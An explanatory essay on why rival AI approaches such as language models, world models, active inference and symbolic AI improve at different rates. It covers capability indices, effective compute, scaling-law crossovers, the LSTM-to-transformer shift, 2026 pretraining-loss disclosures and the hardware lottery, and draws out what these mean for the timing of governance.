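# Why Different Approaches to AI Advance at Different Speeds, and What That Means for the Timing of Governance

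## Rival approaches to AI and how their speed is measured

Artificial intelligence (AI) is the field that builds machines to do things such as use language, plan and control a robot's movements. It contains several approaches, or paradigms, each a family of systems that share a core method of representing information, learning and computing. Large language models, the technology behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, attract most of the money and attention in 2026. Other approaches rest on different ideas and improve at different rates. These differences matter for governance (the laws, standards and company practices that shape how people build and use AI) because rules that suit one approach may fit another badly, and lawmakers need some idea of how soon a lesser-known approach could become important.

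### The main approaches

A large language model (LLM) is a neural network that learns to predict text. A neural network is a program whose behaviour depends on a very large set of adjustable numbers. During training, the model receives a passage and outputs a probability for each possible next word or word fragment. An algorithm then adjusts the numbers to make the actual next word more probable. After training on trillions of words, the model can write fluently, recall facts and solve problems. Almost all leading models use the transformer, a network design that researchers at Google published in 2017. Developers usually train the model further so that it follows instructions, reasons step by step and uses software tools.

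Reinforcement learning trains a system by trial and error. The system acts, receives a numerical reward, and becomes more likely to repeat actions that led to high rewards. Real trials can be slow or dangerous, so some researchers add a world model, which learns to predict how an environment will change, including in response to actions. The system can then practise on these predictions. Scientific American's *The next AI revolution could start with world models* gives the example of DreamerV3, whose results appeared in *Nature* in April 2025. *From language models to world models* (Chatellier, 2026) lists other uses of the term, including game simulators, generators of 3D scenes and the designs of Yann LeCun, formerly head of fundamental AI research at Meta. LeCun's systems predict an abstract summary of what comes next, so they can skip unpredictable detail such as the movement of leaves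 on a tree.

Active inference is an approach from neuroscience in which an agent holds a probabilistic model of its world and acts to reach preferred outcomes and reduce uncertainty. Its advocates derive perception, learning and action from a single mathematical quantity, free energy, whereas reinforcement learning relies on a reward signal.

Symbolic AI represents knowledge as explicit statements and rules, and finds answers by logical deduction or searching through possible sequences of steps. Examples include theorem provers, route planners, and Deep Blue, the IBM chess computer that beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997. A person can usually trace how such a program reached its conclusion, but someone must first state the problem in a formal language.

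In practice the approaches overlap. Developers train the leading language models of 2026 with reinforcement learning as well as text prediction. In September 2024 OpenAI introduced the first "reasoning models", language models trained by reinforcement to work through long chains of intermediate steps before they answer. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks trends in the field, sorts older models into reasoning and non-reasoning, but treats every model after GPT-4.5 (February 2025) as a reasoning model. World models overlap with language models as well. Angjoo Kanazawa, a computer scientist at Berkeley, told Scientific American that in a way "the LLM already has a very good world model", though researchers do not understand how it works. V-JEPA 2, a 2025 system from LeCun's team that learned from more than a million hours of video, can answer questions about a clip once engineers connect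 it to a language model, according to Chatellier. AlphaGo, which beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016, combined neural networks and reinforcement learning with tree search, an older technique. Because of this overlap, the names of the approaches are still useful for describing methods but much less useful for deciding which approach deserves the credit when a hybrid system improves.

### Level, slope and ceiling

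Calling one approach to AI "faster" than another can mean that its best systems perform better now (the level), that its performance rises more each year (the slope), or that it can reach higher performance before further work on it stops helping (the ceiling).

Epoch AI's data on reasoning models illustrate the difference between an approach's level of capability and its rate of progress. Using its combined capability score (explained later in this section), Epoch AI fitted one straight line to the best reasoning models and another to the best non-reasoning models. In mid-September 2024, the reasoning line stood at 137.3 and the non-reasoning line at 132.7, a gap equal to about nine months of progress at the non-reasoning line's pace. The reasoning line rose by 14 points a year and the non-reasoning line by 6, so the gap had widened to 8.3 points by the end of February 2025.

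An approach that is behind but improving faster catches up after a time equal to the gap divided by the difference between the two rates of improvement. For example, an approach that is 30 points behind and gains 20 points a year while the leader gains 14 will catch up in 30 ÷ (20 − 14) = 5 years, if both rates stay constant. After two and a half years it is still 15 points behind, and anyone who looks only at current scores would see little reason to take notice.

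Ceilings are harder to observe. A straight line has no ceiling, and a benchmark (a standard test for AI systems) has one at 100% only because the test stops there, whatever the approach. Claims about ceilings therefore tend to rest on arguments about method. Chatellier reports that LeCun considers language models inherently constrained because they learn from the way humans have put their perceptions into words. That argument is compatible with language models having the highest level and a steep slope today, so this year's scores do little to settle it.

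### Effective compute

Much of the literature on AI progress uses a simple piece of accounting:

effective compute = physical compute × algorithmic efficiency

Physical compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. Researchers count it in FLOP, short for floating-point operations. Algorithmic efficiency measures how few operations a method needs to reach a given level of performance. If a new method reaches the same result as the old one with a third of the operations, efficiency has tripled, and the developer gains as much as they would from tripling their computing power and keeping the old method.

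Because the two terms multiply, their growth rates add in logarithms. An example with two imaginary approaches makes the consequences plain.

| | Approach A | Approach B |
|---|---|---|
| Physical compute, growth per year | 4-fold | 1.5-fold |
| Algorithmic efficiency, growth per year | 3-fold | 3-fold |
| Effective compute, growth per year | 12-fold | 4.5-fold |
| Effective compute, growth over five years | about 250,000-fold | about 1,800-fold |

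In base-10 logarithms, approach A gains 0.60 + 0.48 = 1.08 orders of magnitude a year and approach B gains 0.18 + 0.48 = 0.65 (the terms are rounded). After five years, A has grown 135 times as much as B, even though their researchers were equally inventive. To keep pace, B's researchers would have to improve efficiency 8-fold every year.

The figures for A are realistic for language models. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* puts the growth of Anthropic's spending on compute at 4-fold a year and OpenAI's at 3-fold, although spending also pays for serving customers and a dollar buys more computation each year. For efficiency, Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, related a model's capability C to its training compute F:

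C = k ln F + b

Here k is the gain in capability from more compute, and b rises as methods improve. The researchers estimated k from three families of Meta's LLaMA models. Models within a family share a training recipe but use different amounts of compute, so differences in capability reflect compute alone. On average, k was 0.168. They found that b had risen by 0.297 a year among the most capable models. Dividing 0.297 by 0.168 and taking the exponential gives an efficiency gain of about 6-fold a year.

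That estimate is uncertain, since one LLaMA family implies 4-fold a year and another 20-fold, and statistical error widens the range to between 1-fold and 50-fold. Differences in the annual rate compound quickly. If efficiency grew 6-fold a year instead of 3-fold, approach A's five-year total would rise from 250,000-fold to about 8 million-fold. Ho and colleagues also assume that a better method saves the same proportion of compute at every scale, which they lacked the data to test. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* points out that engineers cut costs by fitting software to particular chips, and a count of operations misses these savings. Effective compute is only an input, and how much performance an approach gains from each further multiple depends on its scaling exponent, which differs between approaches.

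### How fast language models are improving

The most widely used single measure of progress in language models is probably the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which merges many benchmarks into one score. Individual benchmarks have a short useful life. A hard new test gives every model a score near zero, and within a few years, sometimes months, the best models all get nearly full marks. Ho and colleagues developed the method behind the index to get round this. They assign each model one capability, C, and each benchmark a difficulty, D, and a slope, α, and suppose that

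score = σ(α(C − D)),

where σ is an S-shaped curve running from 0 to 1. A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty scores 50%. They fixed the scale by giving WinoGrande, a test of common-sense reading, a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1. GPT-4 then comes out at 1.60 and GPT-5 at 2.65. The formula predicts 83% and 93% for them on WinoGrande, a modest gap, but 40% and 66% on a benchmark with the same slope and a difficulty of 2. A computer searches for the values that best fit all the known scores at once. The data comprised 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, about a fifth of the possible pairs. That is enough because many models have taken some of the same tests.

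The published index adjusts this scale so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet (June 2024) scores 130 and GPT-5 (August 2025) scores 150. According to *Frontier Lag* (2026), the index's benchmarks fall into five groups: coding, maths, agentic tasks (multi-step work with tools), knowledge and writing.

Since September 2024, the best score has risen by about 14 points a year. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) reported in *The Epoch Brief* that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, released on 9 November 2026, scored 174, beating the previous high of 169 set by OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. Epoch AI's trend line, fitted to models up to June 2026, gives about 168 for that date, with a 90% prediction interval of 164 to 174, so Fable 5.2 is at the top of the expected range. Progress may have sped up, but one model is not enough to establish that.

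The cause of the 14-point slope is also uncertain. Epoch AI found that the index began to rise almost twice as fast in 2024, roughly when leading companies turned to reasoning models and put more effort into reinforcement learning. But its best estimate for the date of the change is April 2024, five months before OpenAI released the first reasoning models. Either the estimated date is a little early or something besides reasoning models contributed.

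A single number also hides differences between skills. Lee, in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, gives GPT-6 Astra 170 for maths and 164 for software engineering, where the older Claude Fable 5.1 scored 167. Lee's overall score for GPT-6 Astra was 166, three points below the figure in the November brief, so differences of a point or two between models deserve little weight. High scores also do not guarantee useful work. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tried six models, including the two at the top of the index, on tasks from Epoch's offices, and none met the standard Epoch expects of an employee.

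Another way to measure AI's speed is to track how fast its cost falls. Roodman (2026), in *The plunging price of thought*, tracked the cost of reaching a given score on five benchmarks covering maths, science and games of skill. Since 2023 that cost has fallen by about 47% a quarter, or 13-fold a year. Roodman and Bye (2026), in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, give the example of GPQA Diamond, a multiple-choice exam in PhD-level physics, chemistry and biology. In January 2025 a score of 75% cost about 30 cents a question with an OpenAI reasoning model. Less than 18 months later GPT-5.6 Luna did as well for $0.0004 a question, a 725-fold drop.

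The pace varies with the task and with time. Costs fell 16- to 19-fold a year in maths and 7- to 10-fold in games. For any given score, costs fall fastest at first, at a rate equivalent to 75-fold a year, and the rate slows to 4.7-fold two years later. Roodman and Bye suggest that companies can briefly charge a premium for a new capability before competition brings the price down. One of their readers, Nils Lehr, objected that investors have covered large losses at AI companies, which would mean that part of the decline is subsidy. *The Price of Progress* (2025), using a different method, puts the fall at 5- to 10-fold a year. All these figures concern the cost of running a finished model, so they cannot replace the efficiency term in the formula for effective compute, which concerns training.

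### Why most rivals have no comparable index

Most other approaches have no counterpart to the ECI. The obvious obstacle is that the index's benchmarks consist largely of questions and tasks that a system must read. DreamerV3, which learns to act in games and simulated environments, cannot take a written chemistry exam, and a theorem prover accepts only formal statements.

A deeper, statistical difficulty is that the index can compare models only if shared benchmarks link them, directly or through a chain. In its formula, capability (C) and difficulty (D) affect the score only through their difference, so adding 10 to every C and every D leaves all the predictions unchanged. Fixing WinoGrande's difficulty at 0 removes this freedom only for the models and benchmarks linked to it. If someone added forty world-model agents and twenty games that no language model had played, an analyst could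 move the whole new group up or down the scale, or stretch it, without making the predictions any worse. The agents could still be ranked against one another and their trend measured in units of their own, but the data would not determine whether the best of them stood above or below GPT-5, or whether they were improving faster than language models.

Systems that can be tested on both games and language tasks could make the two sets of results comparable, and language models do play some games. But the comparison would then largely depend on the choice of test. Chess programs that rely on search have outplayed the best humans since the late 1990s and now run on a laptop, so symbolic search would score very well on chess, but it could not be scored on an essay question.

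Some rival approaches track their own progress. Developers of SAT solvers, programs that determine whether a logical formula can be true, hold regular competitions on shared sets of problems, and the results show how quickly solvers improve on such problems. Using that pace to forecast progress in another approach takes guesswork. Epoch AI faced the same problem in an interactive model of progress towards transformative AI, meaning AI with very large effects on the economy. The model starts from a measured rate in computer vision, where efficiency grew about 2.5-fold a year (0.4 orders of magnitude). It then multiplies that rate by a factor for the difference between fields, and Epoch took the values of that factor from a poll of its own staff.

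Evidence about spending and computing power is firmer than evidence about relative capability, because dollars and FLOPs are the same units for every approach. But using that evidence to judge how fast an approach is advancing also requires knowing how much its performance improves with extra computing power.

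## How much each approach gains from more computing power

The same increase in computing power can improve two approaches by very different amounts. Researchers describe this difference with scaling laws, which are formulas that relate a model's error to the computing power used to train it. They derive each formula by training a series of models with increasing amounts of computing power and fitting a curve to the results.

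For language models, the error is usually the loss, which measures how well a model predicts text. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, explains the calculation with the sentence "I really like chocolate". The model receives the first three words and assigns a probability to "chocolate". The loss is the average of the negative natural logarithms of these probabilities over every word or word fragment in a test text. A model that gave every correct answer a probability of 25% would have a loss of 1.39, and one that gave 50% would have 0.69. No model can reach zero, because nobody can fully predict what a person will write next. The part that no method can remove is called the irreducible loss, and a scaling law describes how quickly the rest, the reducible error, falls.

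### How two methods can change places

Suppose method A has a reducible error of a·C^(−α) and method B has b·C^(−β), where C is training compute. The numbers a and b set the height of each curve, and the scaling exponents α and β set how steeply it falls. Ten times as much compute cuts the reducible error by 11% if the exponent is 0.05 and by 21% if it is 0.10.

If B starts with the larger error (b > a) but has the larger exponent (β > α), A wins on small budgets and B wins on large ones. The curves cross where the errors are equal:

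a·C^(−α) = b·C^(−β)

C^(β−α) = b/a

C* = (b/a)^(1/(β−α))

Take α = 0.05, β = 0.10 and b = 2a. Then C* = 2^20, or about a million units of compute.

The compute-equivalent gain is the factor by which B cuts the compute needed to match A. When A uses compute C, its error is a·C^(−α). B reaches that error with a budget C_B for which b·C_B^(−β) = a·C^(−α), so C_B = (b/a)^(1/β)·C^(α/β). Dividing C by C_B gives the gain:

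f(C) = (a/b)^(1/β)·C^(1−α/β)

In the example this simplifies to the square root of C divided by 1,024.

| Compute (units) | Error of A (multiples of a) | Error of B (multiples of a) | Compute-equivalent gain of B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 0.63 | 0.80 | 0.1 |
| 1 million | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1 |
| 100 million | 0.40 | 0.32 | 10 |
| 10 billion | 0.32 | 0.20 | 98 |

To match A's result at 10,000 units of compute, B needs ten times as much, but to match A's result at 100 million units, it needs only about a tenth as much. At 100 million units, the two methods' errors differ by only about a fifth. Error falls slowly as compute increases, so closing even a modest gap takes much more compute. The size of B's advantage also depends on which method's budget is held fixed. A would need about 95 times as much compute to match B's result at 100 million units.

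If the two exponents are equal, C drops out of the formula and B's advantage is the same at every scale. The usual accounting, which multiplies physical compute by algorithmic efficiency, assumes equal exponents. If they differ, algorithmic efficiency depends on compute. In the example, if a developer quadruples compute every year, B's efficiency relative to A doubles every year, even if nobody invents anything after B. An approach whose users cannot afford more compute will show no such gain, and its researchers may look less inventive than they are.

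### From LSTMs to transformers

Before the transformer, many of the best language models were long short-term memory networks (LSTMs), which read text one piece at a time and keep a running summary of it. The switch from LSTMs to transformers is a real case we can try the formulas on.

In *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models*, Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024) gathered results for 231 models from 2012 to 2023. They estimated that the compute needed to reach a given loss had halved about every eight months, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 5 to 14 months. Over the whole period, that amounts to a gain of about 22,000-fold. In their preferred formula, each year's methods have the same advantage at every scale. Versions with changing exponents fitted almost as well, so the historical data do not establish whether the gains depended on scale.

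Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, looked for the 22,000-fold gain in controlled experiments. They began with ablations, which remove or replace one component of a system to measure its effect. Starting from a transformer with 3.6 million parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network), they recorded how much compute each version needed to reach a loss of 5.3. A newer activation function, the formula that shapes each artificial neuron's output, reduced the compute needed by a factor of 1.17. The reduction was a factor of 1.44 for a better way to encode word positions, 1.87 for a change in how the network rescales its internal signals, and 1.67 for replacing SGD, an older training algorithm, with AdamW. The choice of schedule for the learning rate, which sets the size of each training adjustment, made less than 5% difference.

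Together, these improvements save less than the product of their separate savings. When the researchers reversed four later improvements at once, efficiency fell 1.33-fold, not the 3.55-fold predicted by multiplying the separate results. For the full change from an LSTM to a modern transformer, multiplying predicted a 21.7-fold gain, but the measured gain was 7.9-fold. Gundlach and colleagues compare this to putting a Model T engine into a modern car. The engine might run worse than it did in the Model T, so swapping single parts exaggerates what each part contributed. They then added published estimates for three improvements that they could not test well at small scale: better data, better ways of splitting text into pieces, and mixture of experts, a design that activates only part of the network for each input. The total came to about 76-fold, which left a factor of 290 unexplained.

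The researchers found most of the missing gain when they varied the scale. They trained LSTMs and transformers of many sizes on the same web text, using the same procedure to tune the learning rate for each family. The scaling exponent was 0.067 for the LSTM, 0.089 for an early-style transformer with the four later improvements reversed, and 0.093 for the modern transformer. The refinements made after 2017 therefore lowered the loss curve but barely changed its slope, while switching from LSTMs to transformers made it steeper.

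The transformer's advantage grew with compute. To reach a reducible error of 3.4, the LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the transformer, and to reach 2.5, it needed 29 times as much. Extrapolating to the training budgets of 2017 gives a gap of about 77 times. If extrapolated to smaller budgets, the two fitted curves would cross near 10^13 FLOP, about a thousandth of the smallest budget used in the fit. The transformer was therefore ahead throughout the tested range.

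Gundlach and colleagues identify one other change whose value grew with scale, a new way to divide a fixed computing budget between model size and training data. Kaplan and colleagues (2020) advised putting most of any budget increase into a larger model. Hoffmann and colleagues (2022), whose method is called Chinchilla after their model, found that model size and training data should grow in equal proportion. At 2023 budgets of about 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP, following the older advice would use 3.7 times as much computing power as necessary.

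At that scale, the extrapolated gains are 352-fold from replacing LSTMs with transformers, 3.7-fold from the Chinchilla method, and 2.6-fold from everything else Gundlach and colleagues counted. Multiplied together, these come to about 3,360-fold. The researchers compare the factors by their logarithms because the factors multiply. By that measure, the first two changes, which depend on scale, account for 88% of the total, and the move to transformers alone accounts for 72%. The 22,000-fold estimate is 6.5 times the researchers' total. They suggest several possible reasons for the gap, including better data, many small inventions, and errors in their own exponents.

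A developer who stayed at 10^16 FLOP would have seen a gain of only about 20-fold, less than the 32-fold hardware gain from a decade of Moore's law. The measured gain also depends on the baseline. A series of mixture-of-experts transformers trained with ever more compute appears to improve by 63% a year when compared with LSTMs, but not at all when compared with ordinary transformers, because it is always twice as efficient as they are.

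The 3,360-fold figure is uncertain because it depends on a long extrapolation. The largest models tested had fewer than 30 million parameters and used on the order of 10^17 FLOP, about five orders of magnitude below the 2023 level to which the results were extrapolated. Gundlach and colleagues tested how the total would change if their estimate of the difference between the exponents were off by 25% in either direction. With both curves still matching the measurements at 10^16 FLOP, the total ranged from 485-fold to 35,860-fold. The two scale-dependent changes explained most of the gain in every case, so that finding is much more robust than the total.

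The comparison may also understate how much LSTMs gain from more computing power. Gundlach and colleagues used LSTMs with a single layer. Two layers did worse at the sizes they tested, but that is weak evidence about LSTMs a thousand times larger. They also found very little published work on scaling LSTMs, whereas engineers have spent years learning how to scale transformers. Some of the measured difference in slope could reflect this difference in effort.

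### Evidence from other architectures

Other studies, including *Deep Learning Scaling Is Predictable, Empirically* (Hestness et al., 2017) and *Data Scaling Laws in NMT* (Bansal et al., 2022), on machine translation, found that changing the architecture hardly affected the scaling exponent. On that view, a better design reduces the data or computing power needed to reach a given error by a fixed proportion, while the data determine how steeply error falls with scale. But Droppo and Elibol (2021) found that transformers scaled more steeply than LSTMs in speech modelling. *Scaling Laws vs Model Architectures* (Tay et al., 2022) also found that the ranking of designs can change with scale, so the best small model may belong to a different family from the best large one.

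The two sets of results conflict less than they appear to. Gundlach and colleagues also found nearly equal exponents for early and modern transformers, and little difference between training algorithms. Perhaps most changes shift the curve and only a few change its slope. A change in slope is also easy to miss. With exponents of 0.067 and 0.093, ten times as much compute changes the ratio between the two errors by only 6%, which ordinary variation between training runs could hide. Researchers would have to test across several orders of magnitude of compute to be confident that two slopes were the same.

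Differences in data make it hard to compare whole approaches. Hoffmann and colleagues measured an exponent of 0.154 for transformers, compared with Gundlach's 0.093, using different text and a different way of splitting it into pieces. That difference, between two studies of the same basic design, is more than twice the gap between transformers and LSTMs. Comparing the exponent of a model that predicts video with that of a model that predicts text therefore cannot show which approach scales better. The comparison requires the same data and the same measure of error, and approaches that do different things may share neither.

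### The drop in pretraining loss in 2026

Companies rarely publish the loss (also known as log-perplexity) of their leading models. On 22 November 2026 Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, released OpenAI's record of these losses. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki (2026) proposed loss as a basis for shared safety standards. The measure applies to pretraining, the text-prediction stage before any reinforcement learning.

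*Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026), an analysis for the evaluation organisation METR, examines the 13 models in the record. OpenAI tested them all on the same sample of its own code, which it had kept out of their training data. Loss on this code fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026, and by about 0.156 a year after February 2026, 7.1 times as fast.

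A fixed scaling law predicts the opposite. If compute grows by the same factor every year, the reducible error falls by the same percentage every year, so the absolute drop becomes smaller. Either compute grew faster, methods or data improved, or the measurements are misleading. The published chart doesn't show which explanation is right because it plots loss against date. Raschka would have liked to see the same results plotted against training compute, which is needed to estimate an exponent.

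The philosopher Toby Ord suspects that the break in the curve is an artefact of measurement. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, thinks this is unlikely, but notes that OpenAI changed how its models split text when it moved from GPT-4 to GPT-4o, and that the published figures may not correct for the change. Mowshowitz adds that OpenAI acknowledges the test sample is small.

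*gw's Shortform* (gw, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, offers a more ordinary explanation for the sudden fall. According to gw, OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years. Once it solved the problem, it could apply two years of accumulated research, and computing power it had been unable to use, within a few months. If so, the fall would reflect OpenAI catching up to where it might have been, and would not show that the underlying rate of progress had risen sevenfold.

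Anthropic's figures offer some support for this. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer and lead author of the 2020 advice on dividing compute, published the company's loss curve on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). The values appear in *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), an article by the Chinese AI news outlet 机器之心. Anthropic's loss fell from 0.313 for Claude 1 in March 2023 to 0.279 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025, or about 0.018 a year. It then fell from 0.250 for Mythos Preview in April 2026 to 0.225 for an unreleased model in November, or about 0.043 a year. Loss values can't be compared between the companies, but each company's rate of improvement can be compared with its own earlier rate. Anthropic's recent rate was about 2.4 times its earlier one, compared with about seven times at OpenAI.

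Bigger training runs do not seem to be the main cause of capability growth at Anthropic. Sam McCandlish, the company's chief architect, disclosed that most Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, used less than 10^26 FLOP, often much less. Kaplan credits algorithmic progress for most of the growth. Anthropic still needs a lot of compute for experiments, synthetic data and reinforcement learning, so these statements are not evidence that a rival with little compute could have found the same improvements.

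### Reinforcement learning and world models

Pretraining loss leaves out what a model learns afterwards. 机器之心 lists four OpenAI models with their loss and their score on Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index:

| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

GPT-4o and o3 predict text about equally well, but their scores differ by 22 points. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) attributes much of this difference to reinforcement learning. GPT-4.5 predicts text clearly better than o3 but scores lower.

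In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, Ivanov measured the same effect in open-weight reasoning models, which anyone can download. Among models with equal pretraining loss, capability rose 52% as fast as it did among the most capable open-weight models (95% confidence interval 35% to 75%). So about half of the progress came from something other than better text prediction. Ivanov is unsure whether the figure holds for the leading companies' closed models. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found a speed-up in three of four measures of capability and also credits reasoning models for it.

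The return on additional reinforcement learning follows different formulas. Microsoft AI's technical report on its reasoning model MAI-Thinking-1 (2026) describes a training method built for "sustained log-linear climbs" over many thousands of steps. On a log-linear curve, each doubling of training adds the same number of points, which cannot continue indefinitely on a test with a maximum score. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (Khatri et al., 2025) instead fits S-shaped curves to its training runs. Some training choices changed how quickly a model approached its ceiling, while others changed the ceiling. Two methods that looked equally good early in training could level off at different scores.

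*Scaling Laws for Pre-Training Agents and World Models* (Pearce et al., 2024) found that world models follow power laws of the same type as language models. The numbers in those laws depended heavily on the task, the architecture and how the researchers converted images into pieces the model could process. World models can thus improve predictably with more compute, although no single exponent applies to all of them.

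Researchers who train agents in games and simulations often measure experience instead of compute. Ho and colleagues cite Dorner (2021), who found that the amount of experience needed to reach a given performance halved every 5 to 18 months, depending on the task, partly because of methods that learn a model of the environment. This pace is similar to the eight-month halving for language models, but that figure measures savings in compute. An agent that practises inside a world model may use more compute to avoid real trials. This is worthwhile for a robot that breaks when it falls, but it would appear as a loss under a scaling law based on compute alone.

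### Testing a rival on a small budget

Most new approaches begin with small experiments, and a test at a single budget shows only which method is better at that budget. In the worked example, someone who compared the methods at 10,000 units would conclude that B was ten times less efficient and might cancel it. The opposite mistake is just as possible, because A's early lead disappears as budgets grow.

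*Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (Davidson, 2026) gives an invented example in which mixture of experts yields a 1.1-fold gain at 10^20 FLOP and a 4-fold gain at 10^25. To separate the effect of an invention from that of a larger budget, Davidson suggests also training the new method on the old budget. In another invented example, this correction reduces a year's apparent efficiency gain from about 3-fold to 2.5-fold. The correction is small because companies probably compare each model with the previous year's, so compute has had little time to grow. The distortion could be much larger when comparing a transformer with an LSTM from a decade earlier.

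Small tests can also mislead researchers about which improvements matter. In *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) trained combinations of public model designs and public datasets from 2019 to 2025, using up to 10^19 FLOP. At that scale, better data had raised efficiency 12-fold and better models 3.7-fold. They warn against concluding that work on models mattered less. Much of that work made large training runs possible by preventing them from becoming unstable or running out of memory, a benefit that an experiment on a small model would miss. Such an experiment may also exaggerate the value of careful data selection, which may help small models most because they have little capacity to spare.

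Testing at several budgets is much more informative. If a rival trails by a constant or growing factor over several orders of magnitude, there is little reason to expect more compute alone to close the gap. Its supporters would need another reason to expect it to catch up, such as a lower need for data or a planned change in the method. If the rival trails but has the steeper curve, the formula for C* estimates the budget at which it would take the lead. That estimate is very sensitive to the difference in exponents. In the worked example, a difference of 0.05 puts the crossing at about 1 million units, while a difference of 0.04 would put it at 34 million and 0.06 at about 100,000.

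Even a well-measured slope may not hold outside the range in which it was measured. The method may become unstable in larger runs, or it may run so inefficiently on available chips that nobody can afford to scale it further. These are reasons to be cautious about AXIOM, an active inference system with encouraging results in small, simple games. Such systems still deserve attention, because a first measurement of the slope takes little computing power. Gundlach and colleagues, for example, ran their final experiments in three days on eight graphics processors of a type introduced in 2017.

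## How hardware, money and researchers gather around a leading approach

Scaling laws measure compute in arithmetic operations, but developers pay for time on chips, and the same number of operations may take a chip much longer for one method than for another. A method that runs well on existing chips allows more experiments per dollar. Its results attract investors and researchers, who buy more of those chips and write more software for that kind of method. Over time this can lead to lock-in, where an approach stays ahead because of the hardware, software, money and researchers it has accumulated, regardless of its merits.

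### Why matrix multiplication suits GPUs

Most large AI models run on graphics processing units (GPUs), chips that engineers first developed for video games and animation. A GPU contains thousands of simple arithmetic units working in parallel. Fetching a number from memory takes much longer than adding or multiplying it, so the chip gets close to full speed only if it does many operations with each number it fetches.

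Dense matrix multiplication meets this condition very well. A matrix is a grid of numbers, and "dense" means that most of them are not zero. Multiplying two n × n matrices takes about 2n³ operations but involves only 3n² numbers (two grids to read and one to write). For n = 1,000, that is 2 billion operations on 3 million numbers, or about 670 operations per number. Every step is the same multiplication and addition, and the order is known in advance, so engineers can divide the work evenly. Transformers and many other neural networks spend most of their computing time on such multiplications.

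When most entries in a matrix are zero, sparse computation saves arithmetic by skipping them. But the software must keep track of where each remaining entry belongs and fetch numbers from scattered places in memory. A method that needs a tenth of the operations but performs them at a twentieth of the speed takes twice as long.

GPUs also handle branching inefficiently. Nvidia's GPUs run threads, or streams of instructions, in groups of 32 that carry out the same instruction together. When a condition sends some threads in a group down one path and the rest down another, the chip runs the two paths in turn, leaving part of the group idle each time. Symbolic search programs branch constantly because they decide at every step which possibility to explore next.

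Message passing is common in probabilistic models, including some active inference systems. Each variable in a network combines messages from its neighbours and sends out new ones. A message may contain only a few numbers, and some messages can't be computed until others arrive, so much of the GPU sits idle. Programmers can sometimes group these calculations into larger batches, but that takes time and skill.

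### The hardware lottery

In *The Hardware Lottery* (2020), Sara Hooker, then a researcher at Google Brain, coined the term "hardware lottery" for cases in which a research idea wins because it suits the available hardware and software, and not because it is better than the alternatives.

Neural networks are Hooker's main example of an idea that took a long time to catch on. Researchers invented backpropagation, the standard method for working out how to adjust a network's numbers, in 1963, and others reinvented it in 1976 and 1988. By 1989 researchers had combined it with convolutional networks, a design for recognising images, but wide acceptance took roughly another two decades. CPUs, the ordinary processors of the time, handled complicated instructions well but largely one at a time, and training a network with many layers overwhelmed their connection to memory. Several specialised machines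 of the 1980s did not help, because their makers had designed them for logic programs in LISP and Prolog, the favourite languages of symbolic AI.

In the 2000s, researchers began to train neural networks on GPUs, which greatly reduced the hardware they needed. In 2012, a team at Google used 16,000 CPU cores to train a network to recognise cats. A year later, another team did the same task with two CPU cores and four GPUs.

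This history is good evidence that hardware affected when neural networks succeeded. It is much weaker evidence about why any particular idea failed. A neglected approach may have lacked suitable hardware, or it may have been worse than its rivals, and as Hooker acknowledges, nobody can rerun the 1990s with different chips to find out.

Researchers trying a new approach may find that it runs badly on existing AI chips, as happened with capsule networks. These image-recognition networks are meant to handle rotated objects, and the way parts form a whole, better than convolutional networks do. Barham and Isard (2019), in *Machine learning systems are stuck in a rut*, found that the new operations ran reasonably well on CPUs but badly on GPUs and on TPUs, Google's AI chips. Much of the problem was in the software. Programs for these chips rely on kernels, short routines that specialists have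 tuned for particular operations, and nobody had tuned any for capsules.

Tools that write kernels automatically were of limited use. On an ordinary convolution, one tool's kernel was still eight times slower after an hour of searching. Another search beat a hand-written kernel after about 17 minutes, but a full program contains many kernels. The fastest practical solution was to build capsules from operations the software already supported, which meant copying and rearranging about a hundred times more data than necessary. Barham and Isard call the sudden loss of speed a "performance cliff". They also argue that engineers' success in speeding up five-year-old benchmarks gradually makes new ideas harder to explore.

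A researcher whose method runs at an eighth of the normal speed needs an eightfold compute-equivalent gain to make up the difference, and can run only an eighth as many experiments while looking for it. Capsule networks might have produced disappointing results even on perfect hardware, so this handicap doesn't show that they were a lost breakthrough.

### What a transformer-only chip would add

Researchers with unusual methods don't order chips to suit them because a new chip is a large, long-term investment. Hooker put the cost of developing a new generation of chip at $30 million to $80 million and the time at two to three years, and reported that a chip makes commercial sense only if its intended use lasts more than three years. Designers therefore build chips for operations they expect to remain in demand, above all matrix multiplication.

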